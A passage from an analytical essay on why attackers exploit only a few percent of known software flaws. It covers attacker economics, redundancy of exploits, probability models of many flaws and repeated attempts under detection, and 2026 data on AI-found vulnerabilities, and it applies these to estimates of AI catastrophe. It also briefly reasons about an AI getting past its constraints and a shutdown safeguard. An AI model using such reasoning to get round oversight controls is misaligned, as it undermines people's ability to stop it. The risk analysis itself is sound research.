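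Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. A follow-up attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only about 800 days after the first attack. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already estimated from Symantec's records that attackers use an exploit for two years before replacing it.

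The rest of the predicted order held less well. For server software, the two rarer types of pair were about equally common. For the browser Internet Explorer, pairs that used different flaws in the same version were more common than the model predicts, though a single pair of flaws was responsible. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, with different variable names. Allodi and colleagues argue that this fits their model because the second exploit took almost no effort to produce. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data, but it is plausible, and the case is a rare example of what attackers do when a new exploit takes so little effort.

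The study's data come from one company and end in 2013, and its fullest statistical model explains only about 13 percent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The study also lists other possible causes of the pattern. Only a handful of people may be able to write good exploits, or criminals may have trouble finding suppliers for the parts of an attack. Either would still be a limit of the attackers, though, and would ease if skill became easier to acquire. In the study's model of attacker behavior, as the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, the work-averse attacker turns back into one who might use any flaw at any time.

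Attackers also have to find victims worth attacking. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year, although many are easy to attack. Their answer is that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. For example, some people use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose it costs $2 to find out a dog's name, the name opens one account in 1,000, and each opened account yields $500. Trying a million people would cost $2 million and bring in $500,000. The thief would lose money even though each successful attempt earns 250 times what it cost, because nobody can tell in advance which accounts will open.

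Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the usual picture of security, with one defender facing one determined attacker, cannot describe an internet of two billion users. Even with two million attackers, there would be 1,000 users for each. An attacker who has to work on victims individually therefore needs an easy way to find the people worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. Herley notes that after decades of work on the test, a mammogram is positive only about 14 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who do not.

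The attacker then has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with stolen passwords also needs "money mules", people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form the bank cannot recall. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million. This part of the argument is now dated. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, only as one possible strategy, but by the time of *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), it was the standard example of a way to make money from almost any victim.

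Herley wrote that the profit constraint disappears when an attack costs nothing or the prize is infinitely valuable. He thought neither ever happens in practice, and called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort."

The effort of writing an exploit can't fully explain why attackers leave most known flaws alone, however. Suciu and colleagues studied about 103,000 flaws and gathered ratings from two security services, which marked 28,009 of them as having a functional exploit, one that works in most situations. That is roughly a quarter, several times the share that anyone has seen attackers use. The ratings are judgments rather than test results, and some of the exploits were probably private or sold at a high price. Still, somebody had already written a working exploit for many of the unused flaws.

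### The flaw and its setting

Some flaws are of little use to anyone, whatever the exploit costs. *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk* (Heaton, 2026) compared the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with FortiOS, the software that runs Fortinet's firewalls. Attackers had exploited 33 of the kernel's 15,006 recorded vulnerabilities, or 0.2 percent. They had exploited 24 of the 284 in FortiOS, or 8 percent, a rate about 38 times as high.

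Heaton's counts come from the database of his employer, a consultancy that sells security reviews. When he first published the comparison in August 2026, the database was missing about 180,000 records, and the rate for FortiOS appeared to be nearly one in five. He corrected it in October. Both rates also rely on CISA's catalog, which is selective, and Heaton calls the comparison "directional". But the catalog would have to be extremely skewed to produce a 38-fold gap by itself. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) also points to network equipment, which accounted for 27 percent of the flaws in CISA's 2026 additions.

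The main reason for the gap is probably that attackers can reach firewalls more easily than kernels. A firewall sits between a company's network and the internet, so anyone online can send it data, and attackers can use many of its flaws without a password. Many kernel flaws, such as those that let an ordinary user become an administrator, require an account on the machine first. That requirement has little to do with skill, and it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who has already got in some other way.

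Part of the gap exists because programmers and automated tools constantly examine the kernel and report many minor problems. These reports lower its exploitation rate without making it any safer.

Attackers also care about what a flaw lets them do. MITRE, which runs the CVE program, ranks types of weakness by how common and severe they are, and separately ranks those in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that other people will view, ranks first overall but tenth among exploited flaws. Command injection, which lets an attacker run commands directly on the target machine, moves up from ninth overall to first among exploited flaws. Missing authentication, where a program does something important without asking for a password, moves up from 21st to fourth.

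These rankings fit the idea that attackers prefer flaws that give them control of a machine, but they rest on only 182 exploited flaws. MITRE also warns that some kinds of attack are harder to detect. In one common web attack, a criminal sends someone a link that makes their browser submit a valid request. Part of the attack happens outside the defender's network, so the defender's sensors may record nothing unusual. Attackers may therefore use some weaknesses more often than the rankings suggest.

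Rarely used software is safer because attackers have fewer victims over whom to spread the cost of an exploit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* points out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users may well be cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but it won't be 1,000 times cheaper. If the exploits cost $10,000 and $100,000, for instance, the attacker pays $1 per user for the small program and one cent per user for the large one. The small program's flaws may be just as easy to reach and just as damaging, so the program would lose its protection if exploits became cheap enough.

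Patching is the most familiar explanation for unused flaws, and the evidence for it is mixed. Owners can be slow to patch. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which owners took more than six months to patch 90 percent of vulnerable systems. A third of the flaws that CISA added to its catalog in the first nine months of 2026 had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier, which Rosendahl takes as a sign that many organizations are behind on updates. Patches must prevent many attacks, but these figures can't show how many flaws attackers would have used if nobody had patched.

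Slow patching may help keep the exploitation rate down. Allodi and Massacci found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often a program was updated, rather than on how long people had known about the flaw. Attackers seem to switch to new exploits when updates remove their targets. Where owners rarely update, the old exploit keeps working, so attackers keep using it against the same people and leave other flaws in the program unused.

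### Redundancy

In October 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, explained why exploited flaws had not increased as much as newly found ones. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes the group's reasoning that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones against many organizations. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reported that Microsoft's September release covered 975 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited three.

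Attackers can use a single flaw in widely used software for a very large number of attacks. One of Talos's examples is the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a component that programs use to record their activity. Nearly every organization had Log4j in its systems, often without knowing it, so the flaw gave attackers a way into many kinds of otherwise unrelated products.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos call the general idea the "small-exploit principle". If three or four combinations of software run on 90 percent of machines, one exploit for each combination puts that 90 percent at risk, however many other flaws exist. These figures are illustrative, and an attacker would need somewhat more exploits in practice because machines with the same software differ in their versions and settings. But the number needed still depends on how varied the targets are, and hardly at all on how many flaws people have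 found.

Criminals also share tools. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes "commodified" attacks, which use tools that already exist and are available to the attacker. An attacker with a collection of these tools needs to build a new one only when none of them fits the target. One good exploit can therefore serve many criminals, and a criminal who buys it has no reason to study the thousands of other flaws in the register.

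Redundancy is a plausible cause, but it is hard to separate from the others. If flaws are redundant, exploitation should grow much more slowly than the register when researchers publish more flaws in the same software. Talos found this pattern, with CVEs up 105 percent in a year and additions to CISA's catalog up 37 percent. But Microsoft's September flaws were only about six weeks old when Talos reported the count, and attackers may yet use more of them. The newly found flaws may also be less useful to attackers than older ones. The Symantec data don't separate the causes either, because attackers who use one exploit per software version could be saving money or could have no use for a second.

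The inequality r × ΔN > C helps to tell the two apart. When a second flaw reaches only machines that the attacker can already reach, ΔN is zero, so a second exploit earns nothing even if cheap skill brings C to zero. The Internet Explorer case suggests that attackers may build one anyway when C is low enough, since they used a second flaw in the same version once the exploit was nearly free. A spare exploit can be useful if defenders learn to block the first.

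Redundancy explains why attackers don't need most flaws, but it doesn't stop them from using those flaws. If defenders closed every flaw that criminals currently use, the criminals would look through the others. Some would be useless for the reasons given above, but others have gone unused only because an easier way in was available.

### Living with insecure software

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota makes the broader claim that society gets along tolerably well even with the flaws that attackers do use. In his essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", which Schneier discussed in 2019, he observes that breaches keep increasing and alarm about them is increasing faster, yet the world is doing well and none of the predicted digital catastrophes has happened. He credits a "chewing gum and baling wire" approach that uses methods adapted from the physical world,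 and he expects these methods to keep providing adequate security.

The argument assumes that people are bad at building secure systems. In his lecture slides *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, Odlyzko says half a century of evidence shows that people can neither build secure systems nor live with them. He argues that economics, psychology and sociology matter more to security than technology does. Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019) quotes the essay's conclusion that the "bean counters" understood the basic issues better than the technologists from the start. For example, when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer, the software is no more secure, but the customer gets the money back and the thief earns less.

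Some readers of Schneier's post objected that a lack of past disasters proves little. One cited the "fat tail" problem, in which a few very rare events cause most of the total damage, so many good years can pass before a terrible one. Odlyzko partly agrees. In a line quoted by another reader, he says he does not claim there will be no "digital Pearl Harbor".

The best reply is Schneier's own. He accepts that the argument has been true so far, but worries that it will stop being true as computers gain "automation, autonomy, and physical agency", because security will then be a matter of life and death as well as data. The fat-tail objection applies to almost any good safety record, whereas Schneier points out that this one depends on most of the damage having been to data and money. People can restore files from a backup and banks can refund customers, but nobody can undo a fatal crash, so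 a long record of recovering from repairable damage is poor evidence about damage that can't be repaired.

### Which causes depend on the attacker?

The table covers an attacker who has unlimited patience and for whom skilled work costs almost nothing, but who starts with no special access to the target. Most of the limits in the first group would disappear for this attacker. The effect on the causes in the second group would vary, and redundancy would weaken only partly.

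| Kind of cause | Why attackers leave the flaw alone | Would this weaken? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the attacker | Building an exploit takes skill and time | Yes | This is the cost that cheap skill removes. |
| Limits of the attacker | Good victims are hard to find | Yes | The attacker can afford to study or try everyone. |
| Limits of the attacker | Access is hard to turn into money | Partly | Banks can still reverse transfers, but this doesn't matter to an attacker who wants something other than money. |
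| Flaw and setting | Few people use the software | Yes | The attacker no longer has to spread a large cost over many victims. |
| Flaw and setting | Nobody can reach the flaw from outside | Mostly no | Skill doesn't create a connection, though an attacker who gets inside by another route can use the flaw. |
| Flaw and setting | The flaw gives an intruder nothing useful | Mostly no | Cheap work doesn't make a worthless result valuable, though a patient attacker may find a way to combine minor flaws. |
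| Flaw and setting | Owners install the patch in time | Partly | A faster attacker can strike before more owners have patched, but patience is no help against a machine that no longer has the flaw. |
| Redundancy | Other exploits already reach the same targets | Partly | The attacker still has no need for another exploit, but a nearly free one may be worth keeping as a spare. |

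## Can a system be unsafe when few of its flaws are exploited?

Although attackers use only a few percent of known flaws, exploited flaws are now the most common way into an organization. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the US telecoms company, found that 31 percent of breaches began with one. Abuse of passwords and other credentials, previously the most common way in, accounted for 13 percent. Both figures are based on 19,905 of the study's more than 22,000 breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or by people misusing their access. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted bug-hunting, and attributes the high share of exploited flaws to slow patching instead.

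The 31 percent is a share of breaches, so it can be high even when attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. Suppose a register lists 1,000 flaws, and attackers use only one of them, in a popular firewall, to break into 310 companies. In the same year they break into another 690 companies with stolen passwords and fake emails. The exploitation rate is 0.1 percent, yet exploited flaws account for 31 percent of breaches. If there are 100,000 companies, the chance that a given company suffers a breach is 1 percent, which is different from both of those figures. It would still be 1 percent if the register listed ten times as many flaws.

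The dispute about AI is over whether a whole system will fail, but the exploitation rate measures the risk per flaw. Calculating a system's risk from that rate requires several assumptions.

### Many small risks

Suppose a system has n flaws, attackers exploit each one with probability p, and what happens to one flaw has no bearing on the others. Each flaw escapes exploitation with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is therefore

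1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1.4 percent, the ratio from VulnCheck's catalog for the first half of 2026, a system with 10 flaws has a 13 percent chance of at least one exploited flaw. The chance rises to 51 percent with 50 flaws and 94 percent with 200.

Security teams already use this calculation to decide which computers to fix first. *Grouped EPSS*, a page from an online guide to prioritizing vulnerabilities, describes a system with three flaws whose chances of exploitation are 10, 20 and 15 percent. The chance that none is exploited is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 61.2 percent, so the chance that at least one is exploited is 38.8 percent. *What is EPSS?*, a guide from FIRST, the organization that publishes the scores, calculates that with 100 flaws at 5 percent each, the chance of at least one being exploited is 99.4 percent.

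FIRST's example shows how much the argument from unexploited flaws depends on the number of flaws. The 5 percent chance of disaster worked out earlier was for an AI with a single flaw. If the AI had 100 independent flaws, each with the same 5 percent chance of being exploited and each fatal if exploited, the chance of disaster would be 99.4 percent, close to the 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky reportedly gave for Roose's death.

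Defenders also cannot remove the risk by fixing only the flaws that look dangerous. Mell and Spring listed every flaw that had at least a 10 percent chance of past exploitation by their metric, and the list covered no more than 60 percent of CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. The rest of the flaws in the catalog had each scored below 10 percent. Mell and Spring explain that so many flaws have a low chance of exploitation that attackers end up using a good number of them.

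### Exploited somewhere, or exploited here?

The weakest part of this calculation is p. The 1.4 percent is the share of flaws that anyone has exploited anywhere, so the 94 percent for 200 flaws is the chance that at least one of them has been used against some system. The chance of an attack on this particular system is much lower because, as the Cyentia Institute found, attackers use most of the flaws they exploit against very few organizations.

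Suppose an exploited flaw reaches one organization in 100, a far larger share than most reach. The chance that attackers use a given flaw against a given organization is then 1.4 percent of 1 percent, or 0.014 percent. With 200 flaws, the chance of at least one attack falls from 94 percent to about 3 percent. But a large company may have far more than 200 flaws across all its computers, and with 10,000 the chance rises to 75 percent.

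An average over the whole register can also be too low for the software that companies run. Empirical Security's *The 500 Organization Reality Check* compared the EPSS scores of all published CVEs with those of CVEs found in company networks. Of all published CVEs, 63 percent had less than a 1 percent chance of exploitation, but only 39 percent of those in company networks did. Of the CVEs in company networks, another 49 percent scored between 1 and 10 percent, and almost 12 percent scored higher. If 100 independent flaws had this mix and each had the lowest score in its band (0, 1 or 10 percent), the chance of exploitation activity against at least one of them within 30 days would still be about 83 percent, though this again includes activity anywhere the sensors can detect it.

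The sensor data may not represent a particular system either. CERT/CC (2022), a US center that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, objected that only about 10 percent of CVEs had a detection signature. It guessed that the sensors were mostly in ordinary offices in North America, and noted that EPSS kept giving low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. A factory that used these scores for p might get a badly wrong answer, probably one that was too low.

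### How exploitation is spread

The formula also assumes that flaws are exploited independently of one another. Suppose 100 systems have 100 flaws each, and attackers exploit 100 of the 10,000 flaws. The exploitation rate is 1 percent, but the attackers could break into anywhere from one system to all 100, depending on how the exploited flaws are spread.

| Where the 100 exploited flaws are | Systems with at least one |
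|---|---|
| One in each system | 100 |
| Scattered at random | About 63 |
| All in the same system | 1 |

If flaws are exploited independently, the exploited ones are scattered randomly across systems. Clustering them in fewer systems lowers the average chance that a system has at least one, and spreading them more evenly raises it. For a system with n flaws, each with probability p of being exploited, that chance can be as low as p or as high as n × p (up to 100 percent). With 50 flaws at 1.4 percent each, the range is 1.4 to 70 percent, and independence gives 51 percent.

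Exploited flaws cluster when flaws in the same system share a condition that attackers need. Suppose one system in five is open to the internet and each of its flaws has a 7 percent chance of exploitation, while flaws in the closed systems have none. The average chance per flaw is 1.4 percent. With 50 flaws per system, 97 percent of the open systems have at least one exploited flaw, but they make up only 19 percent of all systems. If every flaw had the same independent 1.4 percent chance, the figure would be 51 percent. With 200 flaws per system, the figures are 20 percent and 94 percent. More flaws can't raise the 20 percent, because attackers can't reach the closed systems.

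Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos recall a warning by Geer and several colleagues that when most computers run the same operating system, a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. Such dependence doesn't change the average number of systems compromised, but many may be compromised at once after a long quiet period, so a few quiet years are weak evidence of safety.

### One way in is enough

A system can be unsafe even when few of its flaws are exploited, because an attacker who gets in through one flaw has no reason to try the others. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which is enough to break in. An attacker who uses one and stops has compromised the system, but only 1 percent of its flaws have been exploited. If it had 200 such flaws, it would be easier to attack, but the exploitation rate would be only 0.5 percent.

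Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a program that is an extreme example of this, although they wrote it to prove that the number of possible vulnerabilities is infinite. The 622-line program starts with 11 vulnerabilities. Each run adds a new component with five more, each of which, they argue, qualifies for its own CVE number. After 1,000 runs there are 5,011. If an attacker exploited only one of them, the exploitation rate would be 0.02 percent, and another 1,000 runs would halve that rate without making the computer any safer.

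This calculation assumes that all 100 flaws are usable and that someone is attacking the system. The first assumption is unrealistic for most software, since attackers can't reach many flaws or would gain nothing from them, but it barely affects the result. If 98 of the 100 flaws were useless, the attacker would still get in through one of the other two, and the exploitation rate would still be 1 percent. An observer therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether the unused flaws are harmless or could replace the one that was used. A better test would be to fix that flaw and see whether the attacker got back in by another route.

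The number of usable flaws also determines how much patching helps. Geer, quoted by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, distinguished "sparse" vulnerabilities, where each fix reduces the danger, from "dense" ones, where fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security." A diligent team can fix every usable flaw if there are only three, but if there are thousands, it could fix hundreds without changing the attacker's chances.

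The evidence on which of these describes real software is mixed. One study followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code slowed significantly, although the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. Another found that discoveries in two web servers continued at a roughly steady rate, as one would expect if the supply were not running out. Both studies counted discovered flaws, which may be a poor guide to how many flaws an attacker could use.

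### Several barriers and many attempts

So far a single flaw has been enough, but many systems have several layers of defense. Suppose a thief has to guess a password, get past a second login check, and copy the clinic's records without triggering a download limit. If each barrier independently fails 10 percent of the time, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

That is good protection against a thief who tries once. For a thief who makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

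1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

and after 3,000 attempts it is 95 percent. Each attempt is as hopeless as before, but the thief needs only one to work.

The average of 1,000 attempts assumes that the barriers fail independently and that a thief must beat all three in the same attempt. If the same faulty component ran all three barriers, whatever defeated one might defeat the others, and a single attempt could succeed as much as 10 percent of the time. If a thief could keep each barrier open after beating it, the theft would take about 30 tries on average, 10 for each barrier.

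The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful, and it usually overstates the thief's chance of success. A barrier may fail 10 percent of the time because each attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting past it, like a guess at a combination, or because one clinic in ten has set it up wrongly. If the download limit fails for the second reason, an attempt on a randomly chosen clinic still succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. But 1,000 attempts on the same clinic give the thief a 10 percent chance of success rather than 63 percent, and further attempts don't raise it. If all three barriers fail for this reason, the other 999 attempts have the same result as the first.

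An attacker who can learn from failure would succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent. Each failed guess rules something out, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt.

### When failure has a price

The thief with 1,000 attempts also never gets caught. Suppose instead that defenders catch a failed attempt with probability d, and that catching it stops the attacker for good. Let s be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Each attempt then ends in success with probability s, in capture with probability (1 − s)d, or in a failure that nobody notices, after which the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the chance of succeeding before being caught is the chance of success divided by the chance that the attempt settles things either way:

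s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With s = 0.1 percent and d = 5 percent, this is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2 percent. Even an attacker willing to try forever succeeds or is caught after about 20 attempts on average. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of success from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. With no risk of capture, they would raise it to 100 percent.

| Chance of catching a failed attempt (d) | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 10% |
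|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Persistence therefore matters most where failed attempts have no consequences. When s and d are both small, the attacker's chance of eventual success depends almost entirely on their ratio, and it is even when they are equal. A more skilled attacker may both succeed more often and leave fewer traces, so skill can raise s and lower d. An attacker who raised s from 0.1 to 1 percent and lowered d from 5 to 1 percent would go from a 2 percent chance of eventual success to an even one.

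The formula makes three assumptions that tend to understate the risk. It assumes that catching an attacker stops them for good, but a criminal whom one company has blocked can often return under another name. It also assumes that there is only one attacker. If 100 attackers each had an independent 2 percent chance of getting in, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 87 percent. Finally, it assumes that the attacker has to practice on the real system. Someone who can buy a copy of the booking program can fail thousands of times unobserved, then use only the attack that works.

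It also assumes that noticing an attack leads to stopping it. CISA's catalog lists only flaws that attackers have been seen using. Yet Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time for a full fix had grown from 32 days to 43. These figures suggest that d is lower than the chance of detection alone, but they don't give a value for it because they measure fixing known flaws rather than removing intruders.

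The formula may overstate the danger to the defender because it assumes the attacker will try regardless of the risk. Someone who expected a 98 percent chance of capture might not try at all.

### What near-certain failure would take

An argument that a system is almost certain to fail can start from either many usable flaws or cheap retries. Suppose the claim is 99.5 percent, and ignore for the moment the difference between an attack somewhere and an attack here. At 1.4 percent per flaw, the system would need 376 independent flaws. At 0.1 percent per attempt, the attacker would need about 5,300 independent attempts without being stopped. If capture were possible and final, defenders could catch no more than about one failed attempt in 200,000, since anything better would push the chance of success below 99.5 percent. (How often today's AI systems retry, and how often anyone catches them,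 is a matter for a later section.)

Neither route is enough if every attack has to get past the same safeguard. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system's last safeguard will stop every attack, no matter which flaw the attacker starts from or how many times they try. The chance of failure then can't exceed 90 percent, even with a million flaws and unlimited retries. For an AI, the safeguard might be a shutdown control that works no matter which of the AI's other constraints have failed. To justify a 99.5 percent chance of failure, a pessimist would have to show that no such safeguard exists or be at least 99.5 percent sure that it would fail. Neither the number of flaws in the rest of the system nor the share of them that has been exploited has any bearing on either point.

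## Has AI bug-finding led to more flaws being exploited?

Attackers are exploiting more flaws than they did before AI began finding them in large numbers, but in most counts the number exploited has grown much more slowly than the number found. The year 2026 is a partial test of the objection that the exploitation rate reflects only the limits of human attackers, because AI made it cheap to search for flaws continuously. The test is only partial because, as far as anyone can tell, defenders did most of the searching and people still chose most of the targets.

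### How long flaws used to stay hidden

Before people used AI to find software flaws, a flaw could stay secret for years after someone had found it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of researchers they call BUSBY. All of the exploits used zero-days, which RAND defines as flaws without a public fix, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack.

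More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended, so averaging the lifetimes of the others would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used survival statistics, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that flaws were publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. These figures don't measure how long the flaws went unused, because buyers of such exploits, including governments, could have been using them all along.

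Outsiders were slow to find the same flaws. They found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the group's stock in a typical year, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. Building an exploit was much quicker. The 22-day median mentioned earlier comes from this study, and almost a third of the exploits took a week or less. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It also points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival found one and kept quiet.

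Ablon and Bogart gave two possible reasons for the small overlap: flaws might be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few searchers succeed. Events in 2026 suggest that they were at least very numerous. Microsoft's monthly releases had averaged about 100 vulnerabilities before June, according to Dontje, and the October release had 1,415. Across the industry, most of the new finds come from old code in major products, some of it decades old, which AI models can search without the habits and assumptions of human analysts. Dontje expects the numbers to fall once the models have worked through this backlog. If so, the supply of flaws is large but limited, and fixing them will eventually make a difference.

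### The counts for 2026

VulnCheck, CISA and Google all recorded more exploited flaws in 2026, but the increases differ widely. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025, as reported in Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

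| Count of exploited flaws | Periods compared | Newly exploited flaws | New CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's catalog (Garrity) | Second half of 2025 and first half of 2026 | +10% | +45% |
| CISA's catalog (Rosendahl) | Year on year, to September 2026 | +37% | +105% |
| Google (Mascellino) | Monthly average for 2025 and for January–August 2026 | +71% | About +80% |

The 80 percent in the last row is a rough calculation from VulnCheck's count of CVEs for 2025 and Zero Day Clock's count to early September 2026. By that measure, the number of exploited flaws nearly kept up with the number of published ones in Google's data but fell well behind in the other two counts.

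Timing may explain part of the disagreement. VulnCheck's data end in June, just as Microsoft's totals began to rise sharply, while Google's run through August. Google counted 22 zero-days in August, against an average of 11 a month for the year so far. Google's list is also short, so one bad month moves its average considerably. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, puts it at 141 flaws for the eight months, while VulnCheck added 495 in six. CISA's catalog also covers the summer and shows a milder change. Its additions had already grown by 30 percent from 2024 to 2025, before the surge in AI-found flaws, so growth of 37 percent is only a slight acceleration.

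AI can explain only a small part of the long fall in VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs. The ratio fell from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023 to about 1.8 percent in 2025, and then to 1.4 percent. Most of that fall came before April 2026, when Dontje says models tuned for finding vulnerabilities arrived. Documented AI finds are also only about 3 percent of new CVEs. Garrity could attribute 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, out of roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since Google's researchers say public data undercount AI's finds.

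### Fewer per hundred, but more and sooner

Attackers are using a smaller share of flaws, but they seem to be acting faster. In VulnCheck's catalog, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7 showing that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also takes its headline figure from Rapid7. The two companies track different sets of flaws, and VulnCheck's includes many that were years old when attackers first used them, so the drop from 120 days to 80 is a better guide to the trend than the difference between VulnCheck's 80 days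 and Rapid7's three.

A sudden rise in the number of flaws published can produce all of these changes even if attackers behave as before. In the invented register described earlier, the yearly ratio falls when publication doubles in year 4. The share of exploited flaws that are less than a year old also rises, from a third in year 3 to half in year 4, because there are more new flaws to choose from. The median time to exploitation therefore falls, although no flaw is attacked sooner than it would have been.

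The number of flaws exploited soon after publication has hardly changed in the real data, whereas in the invented register it doubles along with the number published. Garrity found that about 200 of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, compared with 194 for a half-year in 2025 and 196 for one in 2024. Since publication had grown by nearly half, the share exploited within a month fell from roughly 0.8 percent to 0.6 percent. The changing mix of older and newer flaws can't explain this fall, because each group was measured over the same short period after publication.

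Attackers also did not get ahead of defenders more often in that period. The share of newly exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent, and the number fell from about 128 per half-year to 116. If criminals had been using AI to find large numbers of secret flaws, this figure should have risen. Google's 22 zero-days in August may be the start of such a rise, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

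Google's researchers think most of the growth came from "n-days", flaws that already have a public fix. An attacker can compare the software before and after a patch to work out what was wrong, and AI tools may now be doing much of this analysis. If so, defenders who find and fix more flaws also give attackers more clues, which puts people who don't update at greater risk.

In November 2026, more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program used by an estimated 100,000 providers, received CVE numbers. VulnCheck, which had published many of them, set up vulnerable copies of the program in seven countries as bait. The first attacks came a day after the first batch of flaws was published. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses. The attackers used six of the new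 flaws and two older ones.

Six out of roughly 100 is about ten times the share of flaws usually exploited in their first month. The comparison is unfair because VulnCheck would have had little to report if nobody had attacked its decoy systems. Baines also doesn't credit AI with finding the flaws. But the comparison shows that the exploitation rate for one exposed product can differ greatly from the average across the whole register. As of December 4, none of the eight flaws was in CISA's catalog.

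### The record of flaws that AI found

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities in Garrity's dataset, or 1.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of all vulnerabilities over the same six months. Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. The dataset combines Garrity's own record of flaws reported by Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

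The 1.4 percent figure is similar to a yearly ratio and includes attacks on old flaws, while the 1.3 percent figure follows a group of AI-found flaws, many of which were probably only a few months old. Other flaws of that age may be exploited at a lower rate, which would mean attackers have favored the AI-found ones. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for the AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

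Some of the set comes from Project Glasswing, a bug-hunting project that Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning that AI-assisted discovery could let attackers hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data. In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of what its AI, Claude, had found. By the time of Garrity's analysis in July, attackers had exploited one of the 126 findings published as CVEs. Garrity complains that the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy.

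One exploited flaw out of 126 is a low rate, but it doesn't measure exploitation among the rest of the 23,019 findings, some of which may be serious and still unfixed. Garrity calls the impact of AI bug-finding so far "real but modest". That fits the published flaws, but they are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of what Claude found.

Google's data suggest that AI-found flaws are more dangerous on average. Half of the flaws its researchers identified as likely AI finds would let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26 percent of other CVEs. Google rated 58 percent of the likely AI finds medium-risk and 39 percent low-risk, compared with 28 and 69 percent of other flaws. That leaves about 3 percent of each group at high risk. Google's researchers attribute much of the difference to people pointing AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything.

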